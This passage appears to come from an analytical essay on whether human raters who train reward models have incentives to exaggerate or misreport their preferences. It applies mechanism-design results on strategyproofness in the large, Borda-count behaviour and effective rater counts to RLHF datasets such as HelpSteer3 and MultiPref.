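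In the running example, suppose each rater's own model picks a if the average of the rater's report and the pool's mean is above zero. The pool's mean is −0.5, which favours b. A rater at 0.2 has a combined score of −0.15 and gets b. By reporting 1, the rater raises the score to 0.25 and gets a, a gain of 0.2 in a pool of any size. Every rater with a true preference between 0 and 0.5 has a similar reason to exaggerate, and envies raters with stronger preferences, whose models pick a.

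Clustering, in which the developer groups raters with similar reports and trains one model per group, has the same weakness at the boundaries. Suppose one group's average report is 0.6, the other's is −0.4, and the developer assigns each rater to the nearer average, which puts the boundary at 0.1. A rater at 0.05 slightly prefers a but is assigned to the group whose model gives b. By reporting 0.2, the rater joins the other group and gains 0.05, and this gain does not shrink as the pool grows. Raters far from the boundary don't have this incentive to lie.

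The problem disappears if groups depend on something a rater cannot misreport, such as a verified country of residence. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"*, extend their analysis to participants in a finite number of groups that the rule may treat differently. Raters in one country might prefer another country's model, but they could not get it by changing their reports. Everyone within a country shares a model, so the rule again passes trivially.

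Letting raters choose their own models also works. Jackson and Kremer describe a mechanism for goods that a provider can withhold from individuals, as a developer can with personalised models. It picks about √k of the k people at random and uses their reports to estimate how preferences are distributed. The sampled people's reports do not affect what they themselves receive, so they have no reason to lie. Everyone else then chooses from a menu based on those reports. With 10,000 raters, about 100 would determine which models are on offer, and the rest would each take the one they liked best.

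### Auctions, schools and courses

Most evidence on whether people lie when a rule fails the test comes from markets in which each person receives their own allocation. Azevedo and Budish sort the main mechanisms in these markets as follows.

| Market | Fails: lying can pay at any size | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions of many identical items | Pay-as-bid, where winners pay what they bid | Uniform price |
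| One item each, such as a school place | Boston mechanism | Probabilistic serial; the Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudomarket |
| Several items each, such as courses | Bidding points auction; Harvard Business School draft | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes; a generalised Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudomarket |
| Matching, such as doctors to hospitals | Priority match | Deferred acceptance |
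| Other exchange | None listed | Walrasian mechanism; double auctions |

The role of envy is clearest in pay-as-bid auctions. If one winner pays 99 for a bond and another pays 97 for an identical one, the first envies the second and could have had the same deal by bidding less. In a uniform-price auction, both pay the same, so neither envies the other's price.

Deferred acceptance and the approximate competitive equilibrium are not strictly envy-free, because both break ties by lottery and a person may envy someone with a better number. The theorem still covers them because, in a large market, lottery numbers spread evenly across people with different preferences, so little envy remains before the draw. The guaranteed rate is slower, however, at close to k^(−1/4).

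For every mechanism they list as failing strategyproofness in the large, Azevedo and Budish cite evidence that participants misreport. Studies of government securities auctions found considerable underbidding in pay-as-bid auctions and negligible underbidding in uniform-price ones, in one case with only 13 bidders. Under the Boston mechanism, some parents strategically ranked a less popular school high on their lists. Others wasted their top choices on schools they had no realistic chance at, and some of their children got none of the schools they listed.

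Course allocation provides the most direct measurement. At Harvard Business School, researchers compared the preferences that students submitted to the draft with their true preferences. Students misreported strategically, often badly, and ended up worse off than if they had reported honestly or misreported well. In 2013 the Wharton School replaced a similar mechanism with one that is strategyproof in the large but not strategyproof. In its training material, Wharton told students that "You cannot influence the clearing price", since each was one of 1,600. Student surveys and administrators' reports from the first two years were favourable.

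The pattern suggests that the test predicts trouble, but it comes from separate case studies, and Azevedo and Budish call the evidence on mechanisms that pass incomplete. Passing also doesn't guarantee honesty. Surveys found that some medical graduates misreported their preferences in the US residency match, even though honesty is their best strategy there. Laboratory studies found some misreporting under fully strategyproof rules, though less than under easily manipulated ones.

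The mechanisms that fail strategyproofness in the large are a better guide to rater pay than those that pass. A bonus for agreement gives a rater the same kind of reason to lie as a pay-as-bid auction gives a bidder, and in both cases the gain is personal. The good record of the mechanisms that pass is less informative about shared models, because their participants have more at stake individually. A Wharton student who claims to want a course they dislike may end up taking it, while a rater who mislabels a pair in a pool of 10,000 gets almost exactly the same model either way.

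## Whether a tiny gain keeps raters truthful

A rater who gets almost the same model whatever they report has little reason either to lie or to be honest. A guarantee that no lie gains more than epsilon therefore implies truthful reports only with a further assumption about what raters do when almost nothing is at stake. Economists usually assume that people tell the truth in that case.

### The price of a lie

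The argument for this assumption is that a liar has to work out which false report would help, guess what the other raters will say, and put up with the discomfort of saying something untrue. If that burden outweighs a gain of epsilon, honesty is the better choice. In an evenly split pool of 10,000, the average gain from exaggerating under the sum rule was 0.002. If a full-strength preference is worth $100 to a rater, the lie is worth 20 cents. If the rater does not know which way the pool leans, the lie is worth a quarter of a cent.

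Berker and colleagues collect evidence that such deterrents matter in elections. For many voting rules, no known method finds the best lie quickly in every case. A voter who knows too little about the other ballots cannot be sure that a lie won't backfire. Some people also object to tactical voting as such, and Australian voters have punished parties that told them to rank candidates tactically. However, simple rules of thumb often find profitable lies even where the best one is theoretically hard to compute.

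Little of this applies to a rater comparing two responses. Choosing 1 on a scale takes no longer than choosing 0.2. The rater needs no forecast, because exaggeration never hurts them under the sum rule. The discomfort of lying remains, but it is probably slight when the lie is saying "much better" instead of "slightly better" and nobody can prove it false. If lying takes no effort and causes no discomfort, any positive gain is a reason to exaggerate, however small epsilon is.

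The argument also requires the developer to know epsilon. We can calculate it for the sum rule, but for a neural reward model the developer would have to search for the most profitable lie. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review the same problem in auctions designed by neural networks. Designers estimate regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting, with an automated search over false bids. If the search finds only a mediocre lie, the auction looks truthful in training but fails when a bidder finds a better one. Measuring epsilon this way gives a lower bound on the most a liar can gain, but a guarantee needs an upper bound.

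### When everyone exaggerates

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response a by 0.2 and 40% prefer b by 0.8. If all report honestly, the average report is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.2, and the model picks b. If all exaggerate, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the model picks a. Average utility falls from 0.32 to 0.12. The loss of 0.2 per rater is the same for five raters as for 10,000, since k does not appear in the calculation. (These figures, like the others for the sum rule in this section, come from the invented example.)

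When every rater exaggerates, the sum rule becomes a majority vote, and the loss can exceed 0.2. The loss approaches 0.5 if just over half the raters barely prefer a and the rest prefer b at full strength.

The table shows what happens in a pool of 10,000 raters as the share who exaggerate rises equally on both sides. No individual rater has much to gain at any point.

| Share who exaggerate | Average report | Model picks | Average gain to one more exaggerator | Welfare loss per rater |
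|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.2 | b | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.1 | b | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | a or b, about equally often | 0.0008 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0.1 | a | Practically 0 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.2 | a | Practically 0 | 0.2 |

The largest gain in the table is 0.0008, and the largest loss is 250 times that. A larger pool would shrink the gain further but not the loss, so the welfare loss has no limit even as epsilon goes to zero. Whether all raters are honest or all exaggerate, nobody can gain more than a tiny epsilon by changing their report, so this condition gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

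There is some reason to expect raters to exaggerate, since doing so never hurts them and occasionally helps. The earlier calculation, in which a single exaggeration could lower average welfare by less than 1/k, assumed that the other reports were honest. If half the pool has already exaggerated, one more rater who tips the choice lowers true welfare by 0.2 per rater. A gradual policy would not prevent this, because it also responds to the average report. At a beta of 100, it would switch from almost always giving b to almost always giving a.

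However, the loss depends on how many raters act on so small a gain. If fewer than half exaggerate, and they are spread evenly across the pool, the model in this example still picks b and nobody loses anything. If only raters who prefer a exaggerate, just over 25% of the pool is enough to change the model's choice.

### Absolute and relative gains

Epsilon measures the gain from lying on an absolute scale, and that gain shrinks as the pool grows because each rater has less influence. But the benefit of reporting honestly shrinks at the same rate. Suppose a rater in a large pool has a true preference of 0.5. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0, which is the same as not taking part, helps the rater if the others' reports sum to between −0.5 and 0. Reporting 1 instead of 0.5 helps if they sum to between −1 and −0.5. These ranges are equally wide and about equally likely, so exaggerating doubles the rater's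 gain from taking part. For a rater at strength t, the extra gain from reporting 1 is (1 − t)/t times the gain from the honest report, whatever the value of k. That is four times for a rater at 0.2 and a quarter for a rater at 0.8.

Raters who read both responses carefully for the sake of the resulting model are responding to a tiny gain, so they might also exaggerate for a similar one. This weakens the argument that raters will ignore tiny gains. Raters who do ignore them must be working for some other reason, such as pay, habit or conscience. Whether they report honestly then depends mostly on that reason, and little on the size of epsilon.

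### Requiring more than a small epsilon

Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, make a similar criticism of all the large-market guarantees, including asymptotic strategyproofness and strategyproofness in the large. These guarantees bound each person's gain from misreporting separately and assume that people will accept a nearly optimal report. They do not ensure that honesty is exactly optimal for any positive fraction of participants, and outcomes can differ substantially from the prediction even if only a small fraction misreport.

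Uniform strategyproofness is an alternative to ordinary ε-strategyproofness for mechanisms that make random draws. It requires that, for any set of preferences and any ε > 0, a large enough market has a probability of at least 1 − ε of a draw in which no participant can gain from any false report. When ε is 0.01, in at least 99% of draws nobody can gain by misreporting. Ordinary ε-strategyproofness with the same ε allows everybody to gain up to 0.01 in every draw.

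Nguyen and colleagues construct such a mechanism for allocating bundles of goods, such as places on courses. Participants receive random budgets of tokens, and the mechanism sets prices that balance expected demand against supply. It computes these prices from rounded counts of how many people reported each preference, rounding each count up to the next line of a randomly positioned grid. One person's report changes the prices only if it pushes a count across a grid line. A coarser grid makes this less likely but gives less efficient prices, so the spacing has to grow with the market at a suitable rate.

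The same idea works for the sum rule. Suppose the developer of a 10,000-rater model draws a threshold at random between −100 and 100 and picks response a if the reports sum to more than the threshold. An exaggeration moves the sum by less than 1, so some rater can gain from exaggerating only if the threshold falls within 1 of the honest sum, which happens with probability at most 1%. The rule can pick the wrong response only if the average report lies within 0.01 of zero, so it loses at most 0.01 per rater. If the range of thresholds grows as √k, where k is the number of raters, this chance and the loss per rater both go to zero as 1/√k, and the rule is uniformly strategyproof.

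With the 60/40 pool, universal exaggeration still gives a total of 2,000, and the model still picks a. A rater who cannot change that choice gets the same model whether they lie or report honestly. In the course mechanism, by contrast, a student who cannot move the prices gets the best bundle their budget allows by reporting honestly, and may get a worse one by lying. Uniform strategyproofness therefore makes honesty nearly always as good as lying for raters, but no better, so raters who habitually exaggerate lose nothing.

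In *Divide and Confer*, Best, Quigley and colleagues (2026) require honesty to be exactly optimal at every population size, not just approximately optimal, and then let the population grow. In their model, a receiver must accept or reject a proposal whose value depends on an unknown state. Each of k senders knows one small, independent piece of that state and is more eager for acceptance than the receiver is. As k grows, the total information stays constant and each sender's share shrinks.

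The receiver would like to accept whenever the reported state is good enough for her. This gives each sender a reason to report a signal higher than the true one, because the lie matters only when it turns a rejection into an acceptance that the sender wants. The gain from lying shrinks as 1/√k, so this rule would pass a test of approximate honesty in the limit. Yet if all senders reported the highest possible signal, the receiver would always accept and learn nothing.

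An example with two senders shows how an exact rule works. Each sender's signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the state is the sum of the two signals. If the receiver accepts, its payoff is the state and each sender's payoff is the state plus 3, so the senders always want acceptance. Under the rule, the receiver rejects if the reported sum is negative, accepts if it is 0, and accepts with probability 1/3 if it is 1 or 2. Suppose a sender with signal 0 reports 1.

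- If the other signal is −1, the lie turns a rejection into an acceptance worth 2.
- If the other signal is 0, the lie cuts the chance of an acceptance worth 3 from 1 to 1/3, which costs the sender 2.
- If the other signal is 1, the lie changes nothing.

The gain and the loss cancel, so the sender has no reason to lie. The receiver's expected payoff is 4/27. It would be 4/9 if she could see the signals herself, and 0 if one sender knew both signals, because that sender would always push for acceptance.

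With many senders, the optimal rule has a similar form. It accepts intermediate reported states and rejects low and extremely high ones, so senders who exaggerate risk making the total look too good. Even in the limit, the receiver does strictly worse than she would with honest information. Best and colleagues attribute this to the way the population in their model grows. If each additional sender brought new information, the conflict of interest would disappear in the limit.

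The interval rule does not transfer directly because their senders agree with one another and disagree with the receiver, while raters disagree among themselves. But the order of the two steps does matter for raters. If honesty must be exactly optimal at every k, then by Jackson and Kremer's argument a rule for two responses cannot depend on how strongly raters feel. In the 60/40 example, a majority vote then loses 0.2 per rater at every pool size, and following a randomly chosen rater loses 0.12 on average. Strategyproofness in the large appears to avoid this loss, but only if raters stay honest when they have almost nothing to gain by it.

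### Counting a lie in honest votes

Berker and colleagues count how many extra honest votes a lie is worth, which captures a relative advantage of the kind calculated above. A voting rule's manipulation leverage is the largest such count over all elections, voters and false ballots. The count must be high enough that adding even more copies of the voter's honest ballot would still serve the voter at least as well as the lie. The measure requires no assumption about what voters believe or how strongly they feel.

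For the Borda count with M candidates, the leverage is M − 2, regardless of the number of voters. If a voter prefers x to y, an honest ballot adds at least one point to x's lead over y, and any ballot adds at most M − 1, as in Carroll's construction. M − 2 extra honest ballots therefore make up the difference.

Other rules have much higher leverage. Under plurality, an honest vote for a favourite with no chance of winning does nothing to help the better of two front-runners. Adding copies of that vote does not help either, until there are enough to elect the favourite. The table uses a pool of about 1,000 raters and four responses.

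| Rule | Manipulation leverage with k voters and M candidates | About 1,000 raters, four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | M − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (k − 1)/2, rounded up | About 500 |
| Minimax | About k × (M − 2)/(M − 1) | About 670 |
| Single transferable vote | k − 1 | About 1,000 |
| Black's rule | k − 1 | About 1,000 |

By Carroll's measure, the Borda count was more manipulable than plurality. The two measures differ because Carroll's depends on how often a lie decides the outcome, while leverage depends only on the worst possible election. Under plurality, raters may rarely have a chance to gain by lying, but when they do, one liar can have as much influence as hundreds of honest voters.

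The sum rule has unlimited leverage, because a lie by a rater with a mild enough preference can be worth any number of honest reports. A scale with a smallest non-zero strength would cap the leverage. On a scale of whole numbers from −3 to 3, for example, raters with any preference must report at least a third of the maximum, so a lie is worth at most two extra honest reports.

Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule does better than the Borda count in this respect if it treats all voters alike and makes it possible for every candidate to win. If such a rule's leverage has a ceiling that holds for every number of voters, the ceiling is at least M − 2. Without the second condition, a rule could ignore all but three candidates and run a Borda count among those, which would give a leverage of 1. The result extends the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by showing how much a lie must sometimes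 be worth.

For an odd number of voters, any rule that treats voters alike and follows the majority whenever the ballots contain only two rankings has a leverage of at least (k − 1)/2. The Borda count can fall below this bound because it sometimes rejects the majority's favourite.

A ceiling that does not depend on k also helps when everyone is deciding whether to lie. If the rule gives each honest voter M − 2 extra copies of their ballot, honesty is at least as good as any lie under the Borda count, whatever the others do. Berker and colleagues show that this fails under rules that follow the majority in the sense just described, using an example of three voters with cyclic preferences in which at least one gains by lying, however many copies honest voters receive. A developer cannot hand out such copies without knowing who is honest, but the Borda result also applies if liars lose weight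 instead. With four responses, if lying always reduced a rater's weight by two thirds, no rater could gain by lying under the Borda count, whatever the size of the pool.

### The Borda count inside a reward model

Ordinary reward model training already behaves like a Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for raters with different preferences whose comparisons train one model. At the best fit, the Bradley-Terry model's predicted win rates for a response, added up over all its rivals, equal the total of its win rates in the raters' labels. The predicted total rises with the response's reward, so a response that wins more often on average gets a higher reward. The average win rate is the response's Borda count. A standard penalty on large rewards does not change the order.

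The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of responses, and a model that can assign any reward to any response. Raters must also be drawn uniformly for each to count equally. Real pipelines meet none of these conditions exactly. Developers typically sample responses from a language model, and a neural network's rewards for different responses depend on shared parameters. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned rewards closely matched the Borda count and differed from average utility.

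In their model, raters always pick the response they prefer, so a label doesn't show how strong the preference is. In the 60/40 example, honest comparisons then favour a by 60 to 40, and the model learns to give a. The outcome and the loss of 0.2 per rater are the same as under the sum rule when everybody exaggerates, even though every rater is truthful. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training reduces this content, although it matters a great deal to the minority who need it.

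Such a rater has nothing to exaggerate when there are only two responses, but with more, the rater can mislabel comparisons between a strong rival and third responses, and the M − 2 ceiling applies. Berker and colleagues prove the ceiling for rankings, but their proof uses only the least that an honest ballot can add to x's lead over y and the most that any ballot can add. The ceiling should therefore also hold for a rater whose pairwise labels don't fit any ranking.

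Whether the ceiling is useful depends on M. For a leaderboard of ten models, the ceiling is 8. For a chatbot, M is the number of possible responses to a prompt, which is practically unlimited. The number of pairs the developer assigns each rater sets a tighter limit in practice, because a rater who judges 20 pairs can mislabel at most 20.

Misreports can raise welfare under the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses. Response x is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, y is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and z is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers x to each of the others. But y beats z by 90 to 10, so y wins 65% of its comparisons against 60% for x, and reward learning ranks y first. If slightly more than a tenth of all raters, all of them supporters of x, falsely labelled z better than y, y's win rate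 would drop below 60% and x would come first. By this calculation from their numbers, average utility would rise from 2.8 to 6, because the false labels give more weight to raters who strongly prefer x, and honest labels don't record how strong a preference is.

### Evidence on behaviour

Siththaranjan and colleagues infer from voting theory that raters have a reason to misreport. Neither they nor Kleine Buening and colleagues measure how often raters do so. Evidence from elections can partly substitute for that measurement, because a voter in a large district, like a rater in a large pool, has almost no chance of changing the result.

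Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, used data from Japanese general elections to estimate that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters are strategic, meaning that they vote as if their own ballot will decide the outcome. Only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters, or about 1% to 4% of all voters, chose a candidate other than their favourite. Most strategic voters had no reason to abandon their favourite, so their strategic reasoning rarely changed their vote. The estimates are ranges because the model is consistent with more than one outcome.

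*Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) cites an estimate by Eggers and Vivyan that roughly 35% of British voters are strategic. The British and Japanese figures may not measure the same thing, since Kawai and Watanabe say that earlier studies estimated how often people voted for a candidate other than their favourite, which they distinguish from strategic voting. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* also finds almost no evidence on strategic voting outside laboratory experiments for several alternative voting methods, including the single transferable vote.

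These figures suggest that a small epsilon will not keep everyone honest, since many people seem to vote strategically even though their vote has only a tiny chance of mattering. But few people in Japan actually voted against their preference. Raters comparing two responses on a scale differ from voters because anyone with less than a full-strength preference can exaggerate. If 35% of raters on each side exaggerated in the 60/40 example, the average report would be −0.06 and the model would still pick b. If 63% did, the average would be 0.05 and the model would pick a. These shares are only illustrations, since voters usually care more about who governs them than raters care about a chatbot's answers.

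A rater with little at stake may also form no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. Other respondents form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues expect labels to be more reliable when one response is clearly better, and less reliable for judgments about harm, political neutrality or appropriateness.

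Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They find that the inconsistency skews ratings in particular directions, so a large pool does not cancel it out as it would random errors around the true average. On the running example's scale from −1 to 1, 13.2 points is about 0.26, more than the 0.2 margin by which b wins. The task was different, so the comparison only indicates size, but carelessness might change a result as easily as lying would.

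The definitions of strategyproofness barely apply to raters without settled preferences, who have nothing to misreport. To deal with them, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a rater gives the same answer on different days and to differently worded versions of a question, then excluding or downweighting those who fail. As with pay for self-consistency, a rater who exaggerates on purpose would probably pass. The filter could therefore give deliberate exaggerators more influence, because the remaining pool is smaller.

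## Few raters, unequal weights and thinly rated topics

Even the number of raters who remain after such filtering can overstate how well a pool protects against strategic rating. Some raters supply many more labels than others, some labels weigh more in training, and a label on one topic may barely affect the model's answers on another. On a particular question, a pool of thousands may therefore protect no better than a pool of twenty or even five.

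### The effective number of raters

In the running example, each rater i can have a weight share w_i, where the k shares add up to 1 and the model picks a if the weighted average of the reports is above zero. With equal shares of 1/k, this is the sum rule. Shares become unequal when some raters supply more labels or the developer gives some labels more weight.

If raters report independently with standard deviation σ, the weighted average has variance σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k²). For k equal raters, the variance is σ²/k. The effective number of raters is the size of the equal pool whose average would vary by the same amount, so

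effective number = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k²).

This equals k when all shares are equal and falls towards 1 as one rater takes all the weight.

Suppose one rater in a pool of 100 supplies 20% of the labels and the other 99 share the rest equally, at about 0.81% each. The squared shares add up to 0.04 + 0.0065 = 0.0465, so the effective number is about 21.5. The prolific rater alone contributes 86% of that sum. (This calculation and the others for the weighted rule use the invented example.)

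Milder inequality in weights matters much less. The scaled loss described earlier counts a preference of strength 2 twice as much as one of strength 1, so raters who habitually give strong scores get more weight. In the HelpSteer3 data, scores for general, science and coding prompts peaked near −2 and 2, while scores for multilingual prompts clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor behind the first three sets may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If half of 100 raters always reported strength 2 and half always reported strength 1, the effective number of raters under a scaled loss would still be 90.

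Correlation among raters' judgments also lowers the effective number of raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, but they have not measured this effect. If k equally weighted raters have pairwise correlation ρ, the effective number is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.05, 6,400 raters are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

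Correlation between raters' reports makes the average a less accurate measure of what people want, but it does not give any one rater a stronger reason to lie. Each rater still has 1/6,400 of the weight. In an evenly split pool, correlated reports also make a near-tie less likely, as in the earlier case of a rater who was unsure which way the pool leaned.

### A rater with a fifth of the labels

A rater's incentive to lie depends on their share of the weight relative to how much everyone else's total varies. In the pool of 100 with one prolific rater, let T be the weighted total of the other 99 reports. If those reports have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, T has a standard deviation of about 0.04.

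If the prolific rater prefers a by 0.1, an honest report adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the total and an exaggerated one adds 0.2. Exaggerating changes the choice if the other raters' total, T, falls between −0.2 and −0.02. This happens about 31% of the time, so the average gain is 0.031, compared with 0.007 under equal weights.

If the prolific rater prefers *a* by 0.5, an honest report already adds 0.1, or two and a half standard deviations of T. The model then picks *a* more than 99% of the time, and exaggerating gains only about 0.003. In an evenly split pool, the prolific rater's gain from lying peaks at about 0.034, when the preference is 0.15. Concentration gives this rater more power, but for preferences above roughly 0.32 the rater gains less by lying than an equally weighted rater would.

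That part of the range moves if the pool leans the other way. Suppose the other raters' mean is −0.2, so that T averages about −0.16. A rater at 0.5 usually loses by reporting honestly, which adds 0.1, and usually wins by exaggerating, which adds 0.2.

| True preference for a | Chance of a after an honest report, 20% share | Gain from exaggerating, 20% share | Gain from exaggerating, equal shares | Gain from exaggerating, 20% share, others lean to b by 0.2 |
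|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| 0.3 | 93% | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | Nearly 100% | Practically 0 | 0.007 | 0.13 |

*Averages for a pool of 100 with σ = 0.5. All columns but the last assume that the other raters are evenly split.*

Such a lie can also lower average welfare far more than one under equal weights, where a single exaggeration among honest reports lowered it by less than 1/k. When the other raters average −0.2, switching the model from b to a lowers average utility by about 0.19.

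The other 99 raters lose influence because each has a slightly smaller share than before and the prolific rater's report makes the total vary more. In an evenly split pool, one of them at 0.5 now gains less than 0.01 from exaggerating, down from 0.020.

A developer could not learn this from the effective number alone. In an equal pool of 21 or 22 raters, an honest rater at 0.5 gets *a* only about 59% of the time, and a rater at 0.1 gains about 0.015 by exaggerating, half as much as the prolific rater. To know what one rater can do, a developer therefore also needs the largest share. A cap on that share limits any one rater's influence and also sets a minimum for the effective number, which is never less than one divided by the largest share. If no rater may supply more than twice the average number of labels, the effective number is at least k/2.

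### How one label moves a fitted reward model

Real reward models fit labels instead of adding up reports, and there a rater's influence varies from topic to topic. Take a single topic on which the model has to learn one number, the reward gap θ between responses of type a and type b. If a fraction p of N labels favour a, the Bradley-Terry fit sets θ to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Flipping one label changes p by 1/N, which moves θ by about

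1 / (N × p × (1 − p)).

The labels carry N × p × (1 − p) of information about θ. Each label contributes equally, so flipping one shifts the estimate in inverse proportion to the total information. When the labels are evenly split, the shift is 4/N.

Suppose a topic has 200 labels, 100 for each type, and a rater flips 25 of them from b to a. The split becomes 125 to 75, and the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.51. The formula gives 25 × 4/200 = 0.5. If 50,000 labels inform the same gap between a and b, the same 25 flips move it by 0.002. If beta is 10 and the old model gave both types equally often, the shift of 0.5 raises the probability of a from 50% to about 99%, while the shift of 0.002 raises it to 50.5%.

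With many features, a label gives information only about the features on which the two responses differ. The formula Huang and colleagues print for a vote's influence has an extra factor of p × (1 − p), which would put the shift on the 200-label topic at only 0.13, a quarter of what an exact refit gives. The reversals they report come from exact refits, so the formula does not affect them.

A surprising label also has more influence than an expected one. If the model predicts that a wins 90% of the time, a label for b pulls on the fit nine times as hard as a label for a. Two such votes decided first place on Chatbot Arena. Both were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and they kept it in second place. It had played more matches than any other model on the site, so a lack of data does not explain the result. By contrast, when Huang and colleagues removed a random 1%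 of the votes, or about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials.

A large dataset may contain few labels that bear on a particular feature, because the responses being compared may hardly differ on it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 21 language models for sets of four candidate responses to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets contained even one response that expressed traditional values, which emphasise religion and custom, although many people prefer such responses. At that rate, at most 7,500 of 50,000 comparisons could set a traditional response against another kind, and a false label among them would have almost seven times the influence it would have if all 50,000 made that comparison. When the researchers asked for four responses with diverse values in a single prompt, the share rose to 60%,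 which by the same reasoning would cut the influence of each of these labels by about three quarters.

The features of a neural reward model are not listed anywhere, so nobody can count the labels that affect each one. A false label about politeness in Indonesian competes with every other label about politeness if the model learns politeness as one feature across all languages, but with only a few labels if it learns a separate feature for Indonesian.

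A penalty on large weights gives thinly rated topics some protection. If the penalty contributes as much information as the 200 labels, the 25 flips move the log-odds by about 0.25 instead of 0.5. But it also halves the effect of honest labels, so the model learns less about what people who care about that topic want.

### Rater counts in real datasets

Recent public datasets differ widely in how many raters they use and how many judge each pair. HelpSteer3 had more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, which had 227 raters. Each pair in MultiPref received four judgments, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

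Zhang and colleagues collected the 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompt-and-response sets. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) report 3,500 raters in *PLURAL*.

The table applies the earlier evenly split calculation to each dataset, for a rater at 0.5 who exaggerates. The last two columns give the least and most that the reward model might generalise from one pair to others.

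| Dataset | Raters | Average labels or comparisons per rater | Judgments per pair | Gain if the whole pool bears on the question | Gain if only the pair's own raters do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400 | 19 to 32 | 3 to 5 | 0.0025 | 0.075 to 0.08 |
| Community Alignment | 3,500 | 67 | 10 or more for 2,582 sets | 0.0034 | 0.058 with ten raters |
| MultiPref | 227 | 184 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.079 |

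*The gains assume equal weights and σ = 0.5. They come from the invented example and not from the datasets.*

Topics fall between these two extremes. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of HelpSteer3's 8,063 multilingual pairs, or about 170 pairs. Bash, a command-line language, makes up 1.0% of its 8,857 coding pairs, or about 90. The whole dataset has about one rater for every six pairs, which would mean that about 27 people judged the Indonesian pairs and 14 judged the Bash pairs. If the reward model learned these topics separately, a rater at 0.5 would gain about 0.037 by exaggerating on Indonesian and 0.05 on Bash, about 15 and 20 times the gain in the whole pool. Wang and colleagues recruited separate specialists for these subsets, so the pools were even smaller if each specialist judged more pairs than average.

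Averages also don't show how unevenly raters share the work. If the label counts of k raters have a standard deviation of c times their mean, the effective number of raters is k / (1 + c²). For MultiPref's 227 raters, this would be about 114 if c were 1 and 45 if c were 2. Outsiders often cannot calculate this number because preference data do not reliably identify the raters, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out. Logs of which rater received which task are usually missing too.

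Collecting more labels from the same person does not enlarge the rater pool. Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL, a dataset of about 500,000 synthetic comparisons, from the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries. A language model turned each person's answers to a group of related questions into five comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. This produced an average of about 250 comparisons per person, but a model trained for one country depends on the answers of only 100 people. One false survey answer could alter several comparisons at once, though respondents had little reason to give one because they were answering a general survey on values, not being asked to train a model.

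PRISM, an earlier dataset, covers 75 countries, but Agarwal and colleagues report that the United States and the United Kingdom supply over 40% of its participants. That leaves an average of under 1% for each of the other countries. On a question that matters mainly in one of those countries, the relevant raters are a small fraction of the total.

Early datasets often relied on few people or less careful checks. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that most comparisons had a single rater. With 40 equally weighted raters, the average gain in the running example is about 0.03. Wang and colleagues place Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker data in a first generation of general datasets, in which crowdworkers or volunteers worked under limited quality controls.

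Many comparisons still have only one rating. *ResponseRank* randomly keeps one of MultiPref's four judgments for each training pair to simulate typical RLHF data. In the comparison mode that Cai and Li study, the user who wrote a prompt is normally the only person who rates the responses, so one enthusiast may supply most of the labels on an obscure subject.

Studies can have many raters per question, but only on a few questions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a separate survey in which 15,000 people each judged 20 of 60 prompts. This gave about 5,000 judgments per prompt, far more than in any of the training datasets above.

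### Groups that do not grow

Developers often treat raters differently on purpose. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science prompts, software engineering experience for coding prompts and fluency for multilingual ones. A rule that sorts raters this way is not anonymous, so it falls under Azevedo and Budish's extension to groups, not their original theorem.

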